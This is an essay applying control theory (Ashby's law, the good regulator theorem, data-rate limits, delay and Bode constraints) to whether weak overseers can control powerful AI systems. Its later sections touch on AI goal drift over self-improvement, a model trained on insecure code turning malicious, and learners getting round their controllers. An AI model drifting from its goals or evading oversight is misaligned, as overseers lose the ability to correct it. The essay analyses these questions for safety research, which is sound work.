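### A few cells that make a full mouse eat

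Hunger depends heavily on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after a protein they release. These neurons grow more active as an animal goes without food. Fat cells release leptin, a hormone that makes the neurons less active, according to *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*. Leptin therefore gives the neurons a rough measure of how much energy the body has stored.

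Researchers can make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on with a laser. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes doing this in mice that had just voluntarily stopped licking for liquid food. In 11 such sessions with four mice, licking rose markedly when the laser came on. Other mice with free access to liquid food also drank more during stimulation. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, half an hour of stimulation made fed mice eat more solid food, even when it ended before the food arrived.

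Adult mice that lose these neurons stop eating and can starve to death, as *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* describes. But *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that destroying the same cells in newborn mice barely affects how they feed. The brain seems able to organise eating around other signals if it loses these neurons early in development, but apparently comes to depend on them if it grows up with them.

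The loop also differs from a thermostat in that AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet through the meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the animal can keep eating because the neurons leave behind a long-lasting chemical signal. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes that signal as a form of reward. If so, the neurons can help the animal learn what to eat as well as make it eat.

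Thirst has much the same structure. Certain cells near the fluid-filled spaces of the brain respond when the blood becomes slightly too salty, and stimulating some of them makes a mouse drink even when it needs no water. Drinking relieves thirst within minutes, well before most of the water has reached the blood. The brain uses signals from the mouth, throat and gut to predict the correction, which keeps the animal from drinking far too much before the water is absorbed.

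In people, the best evidence that a small signal can redirect eating comes from semaglutide, a drug that imitates a gut hormone released after meals. Wilding and colleagues (2021), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, gave 1,961 adults weekly injections of the drug or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, those on the drug had lost 14.9% of their weight on average, against 2.4% on the placebo. The drug makes people less hungry but carries no instructions about what to buy or cook, or how to resist food. People use their own intelligence to work out what to do differently over a thousand or so meals.

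That supports the idea that the signal strongly influences behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how well the natural loop holds weight steady, because doctors in the trial were changing the signal from outside. About one person in seven on the drug lost less than 5% of their weight. In a follow-up, participants who stopped taking it regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

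A hungry person may decide to try the new Thai restaurant across town, but no gene encodes anything about Thai restaurants. How can a few cells in the hypothalamus respond favorably to a plan they cannot represent?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, offers an answer in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem". The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, by his estimate. It starts life with nothing useful in it and learns everything from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules that the genome specifies and has its own inputs, such as taste, pain and hormones in the blood.

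The steering subsystem has to evaluate thoughts it cannot interpret directly. In Byrnes's account, it relies on learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each one takes the cortex's current thought and predicts what the steering subsystem is about to register, such as sugar on the tongue or pain. The steering subsystem can use these predictions, so it compares them with the body's present needs and sends back a signal that strengthens or suppresses the thought. When the person eats, the actual taste corrects the predictors. Over years, this trains the cortex to produce plans that the steering subsystem will strengthen.

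In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to create a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. Byrnes interprets this as a learned prediction ("salt is coming") combined with an innate rule about whether salt is good right now. In his account, the predictor did not have to learn anything new, because the salt shortage changed the rule's output from bad to good.

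The division is Byrnes's hypothesis, and many neuroscientists would dispute how much of the brain starts blank. But if he is roughly right, the brain shows how a weak controller can use a strong system's own understanding to oversee it. Byrnes does not take this as reassurance about AI. He thinks engineers may one day build machines on a similar plan, but that nobody yet knows which innate rules would make them safe. The learner he has in mind could also rewrite its own predictors, which people mostly cannot do.

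### Where the learner gets round the controller

Contraception is the standard example of human brains defeating the purpose of their drives. Evolution selected the sex drive because it led to descendants, but the steering subsystem responds to sex, affection and the sight of a baby, not to the number of descendants. A couple who use contraception can satisfy the drive without having children, and the controller has still held the variable it measures. For most of human history, the difference between that variable and the number of descendants hardly mattered.

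With artificial sweeteners, the learner does deceive a sensor. Sweetness on the tongue used to be good evidence of sugar, but a diet drink provides the taste without the energy. Hunger also has sensors in the gut and the blood, which the drink does not fool, and people often make up some of the missing energy later. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight, after finding no long-term benefit for body fat. Having more than one sensor helps the hunger controller keep working when one of them is deceived.

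Hunger strikers can override the appetite controller. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981, while their bodies were presumably sending the strongest hunger signals they could. The sensor worked and the error was enormous, but hunger can only make food attractive, not force a person to eat. Dieters resist hunger in a milder way, and they often give in eventually. Breathing is different because the brainstem drives the breathing muscles directly. A person who holds their breath for long enough will start breathing again, if necessary after passing out.

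Obesity is harder to classify. Where food is cheap and plentiful, the hunger loop fails to keep many people near a healthy weight. Part of the failure may lie in the controller. People with obesity usually have plenty of leptin, but their brains respond to it weakly, much as tissues do to insulin in type 2 diabetes. In mice, the experiments on obesity and AgRP neurons showed a long-lasting loss of sensitivity to dietary fat.

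Learning can also bypass the loop. In *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning*, hungry mice learned to eat in a particular place, and later overate there when they were full. The researchers compared them with mice that had been hungry there but had found no food. The comparison indicated that the pleasure of eating, rather than remembered hunger, mainly drove the overeating.

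So in obesity the controller may fail both to keep its own variable on target and to protect the health that variable once served. It probably also resists weight loss more strongly than weight gain, which would have suited ancestors who faced famine more often than abundance. If so, some of what looks like failure is the loop working as selection shaped it, in conditions unlike those it evolved in.

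### Is this a good record?

Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that evolution should be judged by its result. It selected for spreading genes, and there are now about eight billion humans, an extraordinary number for a large ape. On this view, contraception has reduced evolution's success only slightly.

Defenders of the hunger loop can also cite how steady body weight is, though hunger accounts for only part of that steadiness. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in over 900,000 a year. Gaining a kilogram of fat takes a surplus of about 7,700, so a person who gains that much in a year has matched intake to need within 1%. But a heavier body burns more energy, so weight would level off somewhere even if it had no effect on hunger.

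A different reply is that evolution is the wrong controller to judge. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), urge researchers to look instead at how each person's values form during life. That process has a better record. Nearly everyone eats and drinks enough to stay alive, and most parents love their children, although the rules that train them are crude. Evolution also had no way to correct a brain as it was going wrong, because the rules were fixed before birth and could change only over many generations. Human overseers might notice that a machine had found its equivalent of the diet drink and change the rules the same week.

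That seems the best argument for optimism, and it depends on the overseers noticing. Cannell's count of people is less persuasive because it measures how the drives have performed so far, not how they perform as the learner becomes more capable. The sex drive produced large families while people had few reliable ways to prevent pregnancy. After chemists developed a contraceptive pill, birth rates in many countries fell below replacement level within two generations, though the drive itself had not changed.

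## Work out how much the controller must know

A thermostat can work with one stored number, and the hunger loop contains no information about Thai restaurants. These cases show that a controller can succeed with little knowledge of the system, but they don't show how little is enough. Several theorems set limits. Two of them, both partly the work of Ross Ashby, don't prove that a controller must match the complexity of what it controls, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Such a requirement would rule out Millidge's plan.

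### The law of requisite variety

Ashby published the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and explained it as a game. One player picks a disturbance. The regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table then determines the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, because regulating something means keeping it constant. Ashby called the number of different possibilities "variety".

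One of his tables has nine disturbances and three responses, with a letter for each outcome:

| Disturbance | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so no letter appears twice in the same column. A letter can therefore appear at most three times in the table, once per column, and the regulator can use it against at most three disturbances. With nine disturbances, there must be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, whatever the regulator does.

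In this table the regulator can't even get down to three outcomes. It can produce outcome k for disturbances 1, 2 and 3, but it then needs b for 4, c for 5, h for 6 and 9, and j for 7 and 8. That makes five outcomes, and no strategy produces fewer, because no two of disturbances 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can lead to the same outcome.

In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

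variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In bits (logarithms to base 2), the nine disturbances come to about 3.2, and the three responses can remove about 1.6 of them.

Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It follows from how letters can be arranged in a table, so no new device can break it. For the same reason, it applies only when no letter repeats within a column. If a letter can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum drops to r/(k × c). In another of Ashby's tables, the regulator faces five disturbances and can get the same outcome every time with two responses, because one of them gives that outcome for four of the five. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, accounts for this as buffering, subtracting whatever variety the system absorbs without the regulator's help.

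### Why the thermostat obeys the law

A basic thermostat has only two responses, on and off, but it faces an enormous number of different disturbances over a winter. This doesn't violate the law, partly because most differences between disturbances don't matter to the room. In the earlier example, a night at −10 °C and an open window at 0 °C both required 6,000 W, so they are the same disturbance for the thermostat. The walls and furniture absorb brief disturbances, such as a door opened for ten seconds. The household also accepts anything between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, so all temperatures in that range count as one outcome.

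The number of possible response sequences grows quickly with time. A thermostat that chooses between on and off every minute has 2^60 possible sequences in an hour, which is more than a billion billion. In Ashby's example, a heated water bath is disturbed each minute by a draught, sunshine or a cold flask. Over 400 minutes there are 3^400 possible sequences of disturbances, and a perfect regulator needs as many sequences of responses. A machine with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, can produce them all. So the law requires a large variety of behaviour, but a very short list of rules can sometimes generate it.

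Ashby did find a drawback to controlling by error. The thermostat reacts to an open window only after the room has begun to cool, so its information about the disturbance comes from the error it should prevent. The more steadily it holds the temperature, the less information it gets. Ashby concluded that such a regulator can never be perfect. It lets small errors happen and uses them to prevent large ones. Integral action has the same drawback, since the room returned to 20 °C only after some hours below it.

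### The law as an argument against controlling AI

The law seems to prove that people cannot control a superintelligent AI, because a regulator needs as much variety as the disturbances it faces, and the AI can do far more things than people have responses for.

The assumption about columns fails if people can respond by cutting the power and the switch works in time. Whatever the AI was planning, the machine ends up off. That column of the table has the same letter all the way down, so one response deals with any number of plans. Whether people would notice the danger and reach the switch in time is a real problem, but a separate one from variety.

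People also rarely want an AI to produce only one outcome. If they ask for a program that works, for example, a great many programs would do. The law limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of outcomes, but it doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. A regulator that leaves a thousand possible outcomes has succeeded if all of them are acceptable, and one that leaves a single outcome has still failed if that outcome is a disaster.

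Ashby applied the law to a similar case. A dictator has much less variety than a nation, so Ashby reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". This makes more sense as a limit on how many separate problems Hitler could deal with personally. It is hard to believe as a limit on what he could make Germans do, because a dictator can give the same order to millions of people, and they supply the variety needed to carry it out.

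So Ashby's law doesn't rule out control, but it doesn't show that control is possible either, because it counts responses and ignores how hard it is to choose the right one. An overseer that approves or blocks each of an AI's plans needs only two responses, or one bit per plan, but choosing correctly may mean checking a 300-page proof. Most of a weak overseer's difficulty probably lies in making that choice.

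The law does constrain an overseer when each fault needs its own repair, because ten kinds of repair cannot fix a thousand kinds of fault. Ashby thought that anyone regulating a very large system would meet this limit and have to choose what to neglect, as an ecologist might control one type of infection and not another. But he attributed the difficulty to the variety of the disturbances rather than the system's size. People often overestimate that variety. If they discover that seemingly independent disturbances are correlated, a regulator of the same capacity may be enough.

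He also described a regulator, the "vetoer", that leaves the system to find an acceptable state. It receives only the signal "good" or "bad", and it disturbs the system until the signal is good, so the two together can only come to rest in a state that the vetoer accepts. In the children's game of Hot or Cold, a player who can see the hidden object calls "warmer" or "colder" while a blindfolded player searches for it. Training an AI with rewards works in much the same way, since the trainer has to recognise a good answer but not write one. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. This doesn't violate Ashby's law, because the extra variety comes from the stronger model.

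### What Conant and Ashby proved

Fourteen years after the book, Conant and Ashby made what sounds like a more demanding claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). According to the abstract, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two match part for part. If so, controlling a superintelligence would require something like a copy of it.

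The theorem itself is much more modest. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post written because its author found the original so hard to follow, sets out the proof. The system is in a state S, which the regulator can see exactly. The regulator chooses a response R, and S and R together fix the outcome Z. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is:

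H(Z) = − Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and 3 bits if eight outcomes are equally likely. A good regulator must also avoid unnecessary complexity, meaning randomness that achieves nothing.

Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator which meets both conditions always gives the same response to the same system state.

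A heated room shows how the proof works. Suppose mild, cold and freezing days are equally likely, and the room is comfortable if the heater is off on mild days, low on cold days and high on freezing days. A regulator that gets mild and freezing days right, but tosses a coin between "low" and "off" on cold days, leaves the room comfortable five-sixths of the time and chilly the rest. The entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better to choose "low" on every cold day, which brings the entropy to zero. The same reasoning applies whenever a regulator tosses a coin between responses that lead to different outcomes.

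If "low" and "medium" both kept the room comfortable on cold days, choosing between them at random would do no harm. The rule against unnecessary complexity still excludes random choice, which completes the proof.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A regulator that gives the same response in every state is also a function of the state, and it counts as good whenever no other regulator gives a lower entropy. A "good" regulator also need not be useful. The post repeats an example by Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350 °F (177 °C) and so does very well on entropy alone.

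People usually take making a model to mean reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. In that sense, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, considers the claim in the original paper's title "simply false" (*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, 2021). He reads the proof as showing that a good regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then acted on it, though it may not do this internally. Thobani objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that the definition of "internal model" is so permissive that it includes systems that don't use one.

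### Kennaway's objection

In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway argued that the theorem doesn't cover a thermostat. The theorem's regulator takes the state of the system as its input, which for a room would include the weather, the windows and the guests. A real thermostat senses only the outcome, the room's temperature, and acts on that. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't cover any controller that senses the variable it controls.

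Several readers replied that the loop fits if you divide time into steps. The temperature at one moment affects the thermostat's setting at the next, and that setting affects the temperature after that, so nothing runs in a circle within a step. Kennaway objected that a room has no natural time step, and that anyone who repeats the same diagram forever is describing a loop while pretending not to.

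Another reader thought a household thermostat was too easy a case, and that tighter control would require a model that predicts the heater's effect. Kennaway pointed to a commercial device for precise temperature control. It senses only the temperature and runs a self-tuning PID controller, and he found no sign of a model in its manual.

Somebody else imagined a heating system that measures only the weather outside and uses a good model of the house to calculate how much heat to supply. Such a system would fit the theorem. But Kennaway listed what the model would have to include: how well the walls conduct heat, how powerful the heater is, how warm the neighbouring rooms are, how much heat each person or pet gives off, and any other factors the designer had overlooked. This modelling would save only the price of a thermometer, and the designer would need one anyway to calibrate the model.

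Kennaway seems right that a weak controller can work without a model of the system it controls, even if his critics are right about time steps. If each step counts as a separate case, the "state" that the regulator receives is the latest temperature reading. The theorem then requires only that the heater's setting depend on that reading and not on chance. An ordinary thermostat does this with no model of the house. His list also shows that a controller that senses the temperature directly doesn't need to know about the walls, the neighbours or the dog.

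### When a controller does need a model

Wentworth's repaired theorem gives a condition under which the best and smallest regulator must build a model. The regulator first gets some data about the system and has to compress it into a memory. Later it gets a second piece of information that affects what it ought to do, and it acts on the memory and the new information together. Suppose the second piece can vary so much that any difference in what the early data imply about the system could change the best action. The memory must then hold everything the early data imply about how likely each state of the system is and, if it is as small as possible, nothing else, which makes it a model in the ordinary sense.

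How much a controller must model depends much more on how many different jobs it might have to do than on how complicated the system it controls is. For example, suppose a caretaker has a week to study a large house before the owner makes one request, which could be to keep the piano room dry, to warm only the nursery or to halve the fuel bill. To be ready for any of these, the caretaker has to remember almost everything about the house that could matter to any possible request. A thermostat has the same job every day, so it can leave out nearly all of that information.

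Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend Ashby's intuition in another way in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. They show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having a model, though in a different sense from Conant and Ashby's. This helps in describing regulators, but someone building one still only has to make it work.

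Engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. If a controller must bring its error exactly to zero despite a persistent disturbance, and keep doing so if the system's properties change slightly, it has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

To cancel a steady disturbance, the controller needs to know very little. A constant disturbance satisfies the equation "rate of change = 0", and so does the stored number in an integral controller once the error is zero. This is why the thermostat with integral action could cancel any steady cold, and it also explains Yi and colleagues' conclusion about bacteria.

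A controller needs more built-in knowledge to fully cancel a disturbance that keeps changing. Suppose the air outside the living room cools by 1 °C every hour. The heating the room needs then rises by 200 W every hour, while the thermostat's stored supply grows by 12 W a minute for each degree of error. The supply can keep pace only if the room stays about 0.28 degrees too cold while the cooling lasts. A second accumulator, which adds up the output of the first, would remove this error. If the outside temperature instead rises and falls by 5 °C around its average every day, the room swings by about a third of a degree each way. The controller would need its own oscillator with a 24-hour period to remove that swing completely.

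The copy inside each of these controllers describes the disturbance, not the room. It can be tiny when the disturbance has a simple pattern, and the controller doesn't need the oscillator if an error of a third of a degree is acceptable. Thobani extends his criticism to this principle, and whether a stored number counts as a "model" is partly a matter of taste, but the engineering consequence is the same either way. If training always pushed an AI's values the same way by the same amount, one stored correction for each value would cancel the push. But if the push depended on the AI's own plans, cancelling it exactly could require a copy of the planner, and a weak controller could only keep the error small.

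### What information buys

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out in 2004 how much a controller gains from information about a system. Their result fits on one line:

entropy removed ≤ most that a blind controller could remove + information used

The last term is the mutual information between the system's state and the action, which is the number of bits someone could learn about the state by watching only the action. A blind controller acts without any information about the state. Earplugs are blind because they reduce noise without responding to it. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its opposite, so they can remove more.

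A small game illustrates the bound. A computer picks a five-digit binary string at random, so there are 32 equally likely strings and 5 bits of entropy. The player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than to enter 11111 (or any other string except 00000) every time. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and the entropy falls only to 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and enter 1 for the rest, and one who sees more digits can copy more of them:

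| Digits seen | Entropy left (bits) | Entropy removed | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The last column starts at 1 because the bound allows for the starting conditions that suit a blind player best. If the computer could pick only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who entered 11111 would remove one bit.

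The player's information limits how much they can remove, and they usually remove much less. The game is rather like a combination lock, where knowing most of the digits helps little without the last. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each removes nothing. A heated room is much easier to control, because an on-off thermostat needs only one bit, "too cold" or "warm enough", to do nearly the whole job.

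The bound also accounts for what happens without information, so a controller needs information only for what the system won't do by itself. A marble in a bowl, for example, ends up at the bottom wherever it started, and nobody has to observe it.

### Only the unstable part counts

For linear systems, control theorists proved a precise version of this in the early 2000s, known as the data-rate theorem. The motion of a linear system is a sum of separate patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. To keep the system from running away, a controller must receive more than

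(sum of the growth rates of the unstable patterns) / ln 2

bits per second, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Patterns that die away by themselves do not enter the sum.

The 1 m pole has one unstable pattern, with a growth rate of 3.13 per second, so the minimum is 3.13 / 0.693, or about 4.5 bits per second. A tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds, and so does any uncertainty about it. If the controller knows the tilt to within 1 degree either way, 0.22 seconds later it knows it only to within 2 degrees. One bit can identify which half of that range the pole is in, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 degree. The controller therefore needs one bit every 0.22 seconds. With less, its uncertainty keeps growing and the pole falls, however clever the controller is. A 10 cm pole falls faster and needs about 14 bits per second.

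Suppose we attached a thousand springs to the apparatus, each of which wobbles and comes to rest by itself without making anything else unstable. A full simulation would take far more work, but the minimum would still be 4.5 bits per second. A second upright pole would double that minimum. This result is the best mathematical support for Millidge's point about simple controllers, because it explains why most of a system's complexity can be irrelevant.

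The parts have to be stable together, though. A microphone, an amplifier and a loudspeaker are each stable on their own, but in the same room they can produce a howl that grows until the equipment can get no louder.

The theorem also covers only the information the controller receives, not the other knowledge it needs. A controller that manages on 4.5 bits per second must have the pole's exact equation, unlimited computation and enough force. It keeps the tilt within some limit but may not hold it very precisely. Practical designs use far more data so that they need less knowledge of the system. A cheap sensor that reports the angle as an 8-bit number 100 times a second sends 800 bits per second, almost 180 times the minimum. With plenty of measurements, a controller can use a crude rule like the one with two gains, which worked for both a 1 m and a 2 m pole.

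### Do an AI's errors suit a small controller?

A small controller can be enough when many disturbances need the same response, few kinds of deviation grow by themselves, and the disturbances that persist have a simple pattern. It also helps a lot if the controller can sense the outcome directly and its task stays the same. A heated room meets all these conditions. An upright pole's deviation from its set-point does grow by itself, but in only one way, and the number of parts in the system makes no difference in either case.

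An AI's everyday mistakes meet some of the conditions. They vary greatly, but the controller can respond to many of them by sending the work back, and the AI can then look for the fix. Most of these mistakes also don't grow. A wrong figure in one report doesn't make the next report worse unless the AI builds on it.

An AI's goals could drift unstably over rounds of self-improvement if a model with slightly wrong goals trains a successor whose goals are worse. If such an error doubled every round and the data-rate theorem applied, the overseer would need just over one bit per round for each independent way in which goals can drift like this. Even a thousand ways would take only about a thousand bits per round, and a modest set of pass-or-fail tests provides more than that. The overseer is therefore much more likely to fail because it measures the wrong things than because it has too little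 data, since nobody has a list of the ways in which goals can drift.

The list might be shorter than it looks. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, the model also began to give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. This hints that different kinds of bad behaviour share a cause, the sort of hidden connection that Ashby thought could make regulation possible. A single correction might then remove many faults. However, a developer who checked only the code would have missed most of the damage.

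Rooms also don't acquire new ways to lose heat, but an AI model that learns to run experiments or persuade people can go wrong in ways its predecessor could not. Each of these adds a row to Ashby's table. Some old responses, such as cutting the power, may cover the new rows, but others won't. The same controller could therefore be adequate for one generation of AI but not for the next.

An overseer that only has to restrain an AI by watching one quantity, such as whether it has opened a connection to an outside network, is roughly in the thermostat's position. One that has to judge whatever work the AI produces is closer to the caretaker, and may need to know much of what the AI knows unless it has an easier way to check the results. Millidge proposes a controller that holds an AI's values steady. Its job looks more like the caretaker's than his examples suggest, because values matter in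 every situation the AI might meet, even if holding them steady sounds like maintaining a single set-point.

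## Compare the controller's speed and force with the system's

A controller that computes the right correction will still fail if its actuator is too weak or its response comes too late. For heating a room or balancing a pole, engineers can calculate how much force and speed the controller needs before they build anything. Nobody has these values for overseeing AI yet, but the same calculations show which ones would matter.

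### A heater that is too small

The living room loses 200 W for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. With a 5,000 W heater instead of the earlier 8,000 W one, it can be at most 5,000 / 200 = 25 degrees warmer than outside, so the heater can hold 20 °C only when the outside air is at −5 °C or above. On a −10 °C night, even with the best thermostat, the heater runs constantly and the room settles at 15 °C.

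Integral action can then overheat the room the next morning. The error stays near 5 degrees all night, so the stored supply keeps growing even though the heater is already at full power. After eight hours it reaches almost 29,000 W. If the outside air then warms to 0 °C, the heater stays on full while the stored supply runs down, and the room is too warm for more than seven hours, reaching nearly 25 °C. Engineers avoid this by holding the stored supply constant whenever the actuator is at its limit.

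Even so, the worst result is a chilly night and a stuffy day, because a heated room is stable.

### How far a pole can lean

Suppose the motor under the 1 m pole can accelerate the pivot at no more than 2 m/s². For small tilts the pole obeys l · θ″ = g · θ − a, so the motor can bring back a pole at rest only if the pivot's acceleration a is greater than g · θ. The largest recoverable tilt is therefore 2 / 9.81 = 0.204 radians, or about 11.7 degrees (11.5 without the small-angle approximation).

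For a moving pole, speed counts as well as angle. Write r for the growth rate, √(g/l), and combine the two measurements into one number:

z = θ + θ′ / r

The pole's equation then gives

z′ = r · z − a / (l · r)

Left alone, z grows at the rate r. The controller can shrink it only if a is greater than g · z, so the recoverable region is

|θ + θ′ / r| < (largest acceleration) / g

The 1 m pole can be recovered only while its tilt in degrees plus 0.32 times its speed in degrees per second stays between −11.7 and 11.7. A pole leaning 5 degrees and falling at 25 degrees per second cannot be recovered, since 5 + 8 = 13. One leaning 15 degrees but swinging back at 20 degrees per second can be, since 15 − 6.4 = 8.6. Only a stronger motor, not a cleverer control rule, can widen this range.

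Waiting uses up the same margin. If the cart does nothing at first, z doubles every 0.22 seconds, so the largest starting tilt that a controller can still correct is

11.7° × e^(−r × waiting time)

A quarter-second wait reduces it to 5.3 degrees for the 1 m pole and 1 degree for a 10 cm pole.

Gunter Stein (2003), who worked on aircraft controls at Honeywell, gave two examples in his lecture *Respect the Unstable*. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which was unstable by design, crashed on landing in 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces could not move fast enough. Engineers redesigned the control rules, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

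Stein's other example is Chernobyl. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. He estimates the growth rate at 1.5 to 2 per second, slower than the 1 m pole's. But the operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods, leaving six to eight where the rules required 30, and had disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down. When the power rose, the automatic controller drove its rods in at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow to stop the rise. Stein thinks the shutdown circuits would have saved the plant if they had been on. Later investigators also found that during an emergency shutdown, the rods' graphite tips briefly strengthened the reaction on the way in.

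### How late a correction can come

Most controllers act on measurements that are slightly old. With the pole, a late correction can arrive when the pole is already swinging back, and push it too far the other way. A high gain makes these swings grow, so a delay puts an upper limit on the gain, while gravity still sets the lower limit of 9.8. As the delay increases, the upper limit comes down to meet the lower one. Stepan (2009), in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*, calculated where they meet for a controller that uses angle and angular speed:

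longest workable delay = √2 / growth rate

That is 1.414 / 3.13 = 0.45 seconds for the 1 m pole and 0.14 seconds for a 10 cm one. Most controllers fail at shorter delays. For the 1 m pole, the gains chosen earlier, 13.8 and 4, fail once the delay passes about 0.24 seconds, and only a gain on the angle barely above 9.8 works with delays up to 0.45 seconds.

People's reaction times fall between the limits for the two poles. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) tested 27 people, who took an average of 0.23 seconds to press a button when a light came on and 0.26 seconds when they had to choose between two buttons. They took 0.27 seconds to correct a simulated stick that had vanished from the screen and reappeared. A person should therefore be able to balance the long pole but not the short one, and trying it with a broomstick and a pencil confirms this.

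An ordinary stick has its weight spread along its length, which changes the growth rate. For such a stick, the limit becomes

shortest stick = ¾ × g × delay²

*Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* puts the shortest stick people can balance at about 32 cm, which corresponds to a delay of 0.21 seconds. This delay is near the top of the 0.08 to 0.22 second range that *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* gives for balancing on a fingertip.

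Kovacs and colleagues also had their subjects use a computer mouse to balance simulated sticks, with up to 0.3 seconds of added delay. The shortest stick each person could balance grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. But everyone needed a stick longer than the formula's minimum. In a similar test, Kovacs and Insperger (2018) found that people needed sticks 2 to 3.5 times as long as that minimum.

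Imprecision probably explains much of the difference. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a controller with perfect gains could balance a stick as short as about 0.7 m. According to Kovacs and colleagues, a controller whose response to the angle may be wrong by 10% needs a stick of at least about 1.7 m, and one that may be wrong by 50% needs 6.4 m. So a controller that reacts late also has to be accurate, unless the system is very slow.

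A controller with more information can tolerate a somewhat longer delay. Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2018), in *Saturation limits the contribution of acceleration feedback to balancing against reaction delay*, report that a controller which also senses acceleration can tolerate about 40% more delay. They then modelled a standing person whose ankles had limited strength. With acceleration feedback, the model could stay upright after a small push but fall after a large one. They connect this with falls among inactive old people, who tend to have slower reactions and weaker muscles.

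A controller with a good model could predict where the pole is now from where it was. But if an unpredictable gust of wind hits the pole during the delay, the controller can't correct for it until the delay is over.

### Bode's integral

Even a controller that is fast and strong enough has to make some disturbances worse. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, found the rule in the 1940s. It uses a quantity called sensitivity, S, which compares the effect of a disturbance with and without feedback. If disturbances of a certain frequency have half their usual effect when the controller is running, S is 0.5 at that frequency. If they have twice their usual effect, S is 2. For a stable system,

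∫ ln |S| dω = 0

where ω is the frequency and the integral runs from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two have to cancel. A controller that halves disturbances across one band of frequencies must double them across another band of the same width, for example, or amplify them by 7% across a band ten times as wide. For an unstable system, amplification has to outweigh suppression:

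∫ ln |S| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates)

The rule applies to every linear controller that stabilises the system, provided that the controller and the system both respond only over a limited range of frequencies, as all real ones do.

Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. He argues that spreading it very thinly over a huge range of frequencies won't work, because the hardware would have to behave predictably over that whole range, and real hardware doesn't. A person balancing a pole can respond at up to about 2 cycles per second. By Stein's formula, a person who spread the dirt evenly over that range would still amplify disturbances by a factor of 2.2 with the 1 m pole and about 12 with the 10 cm one.

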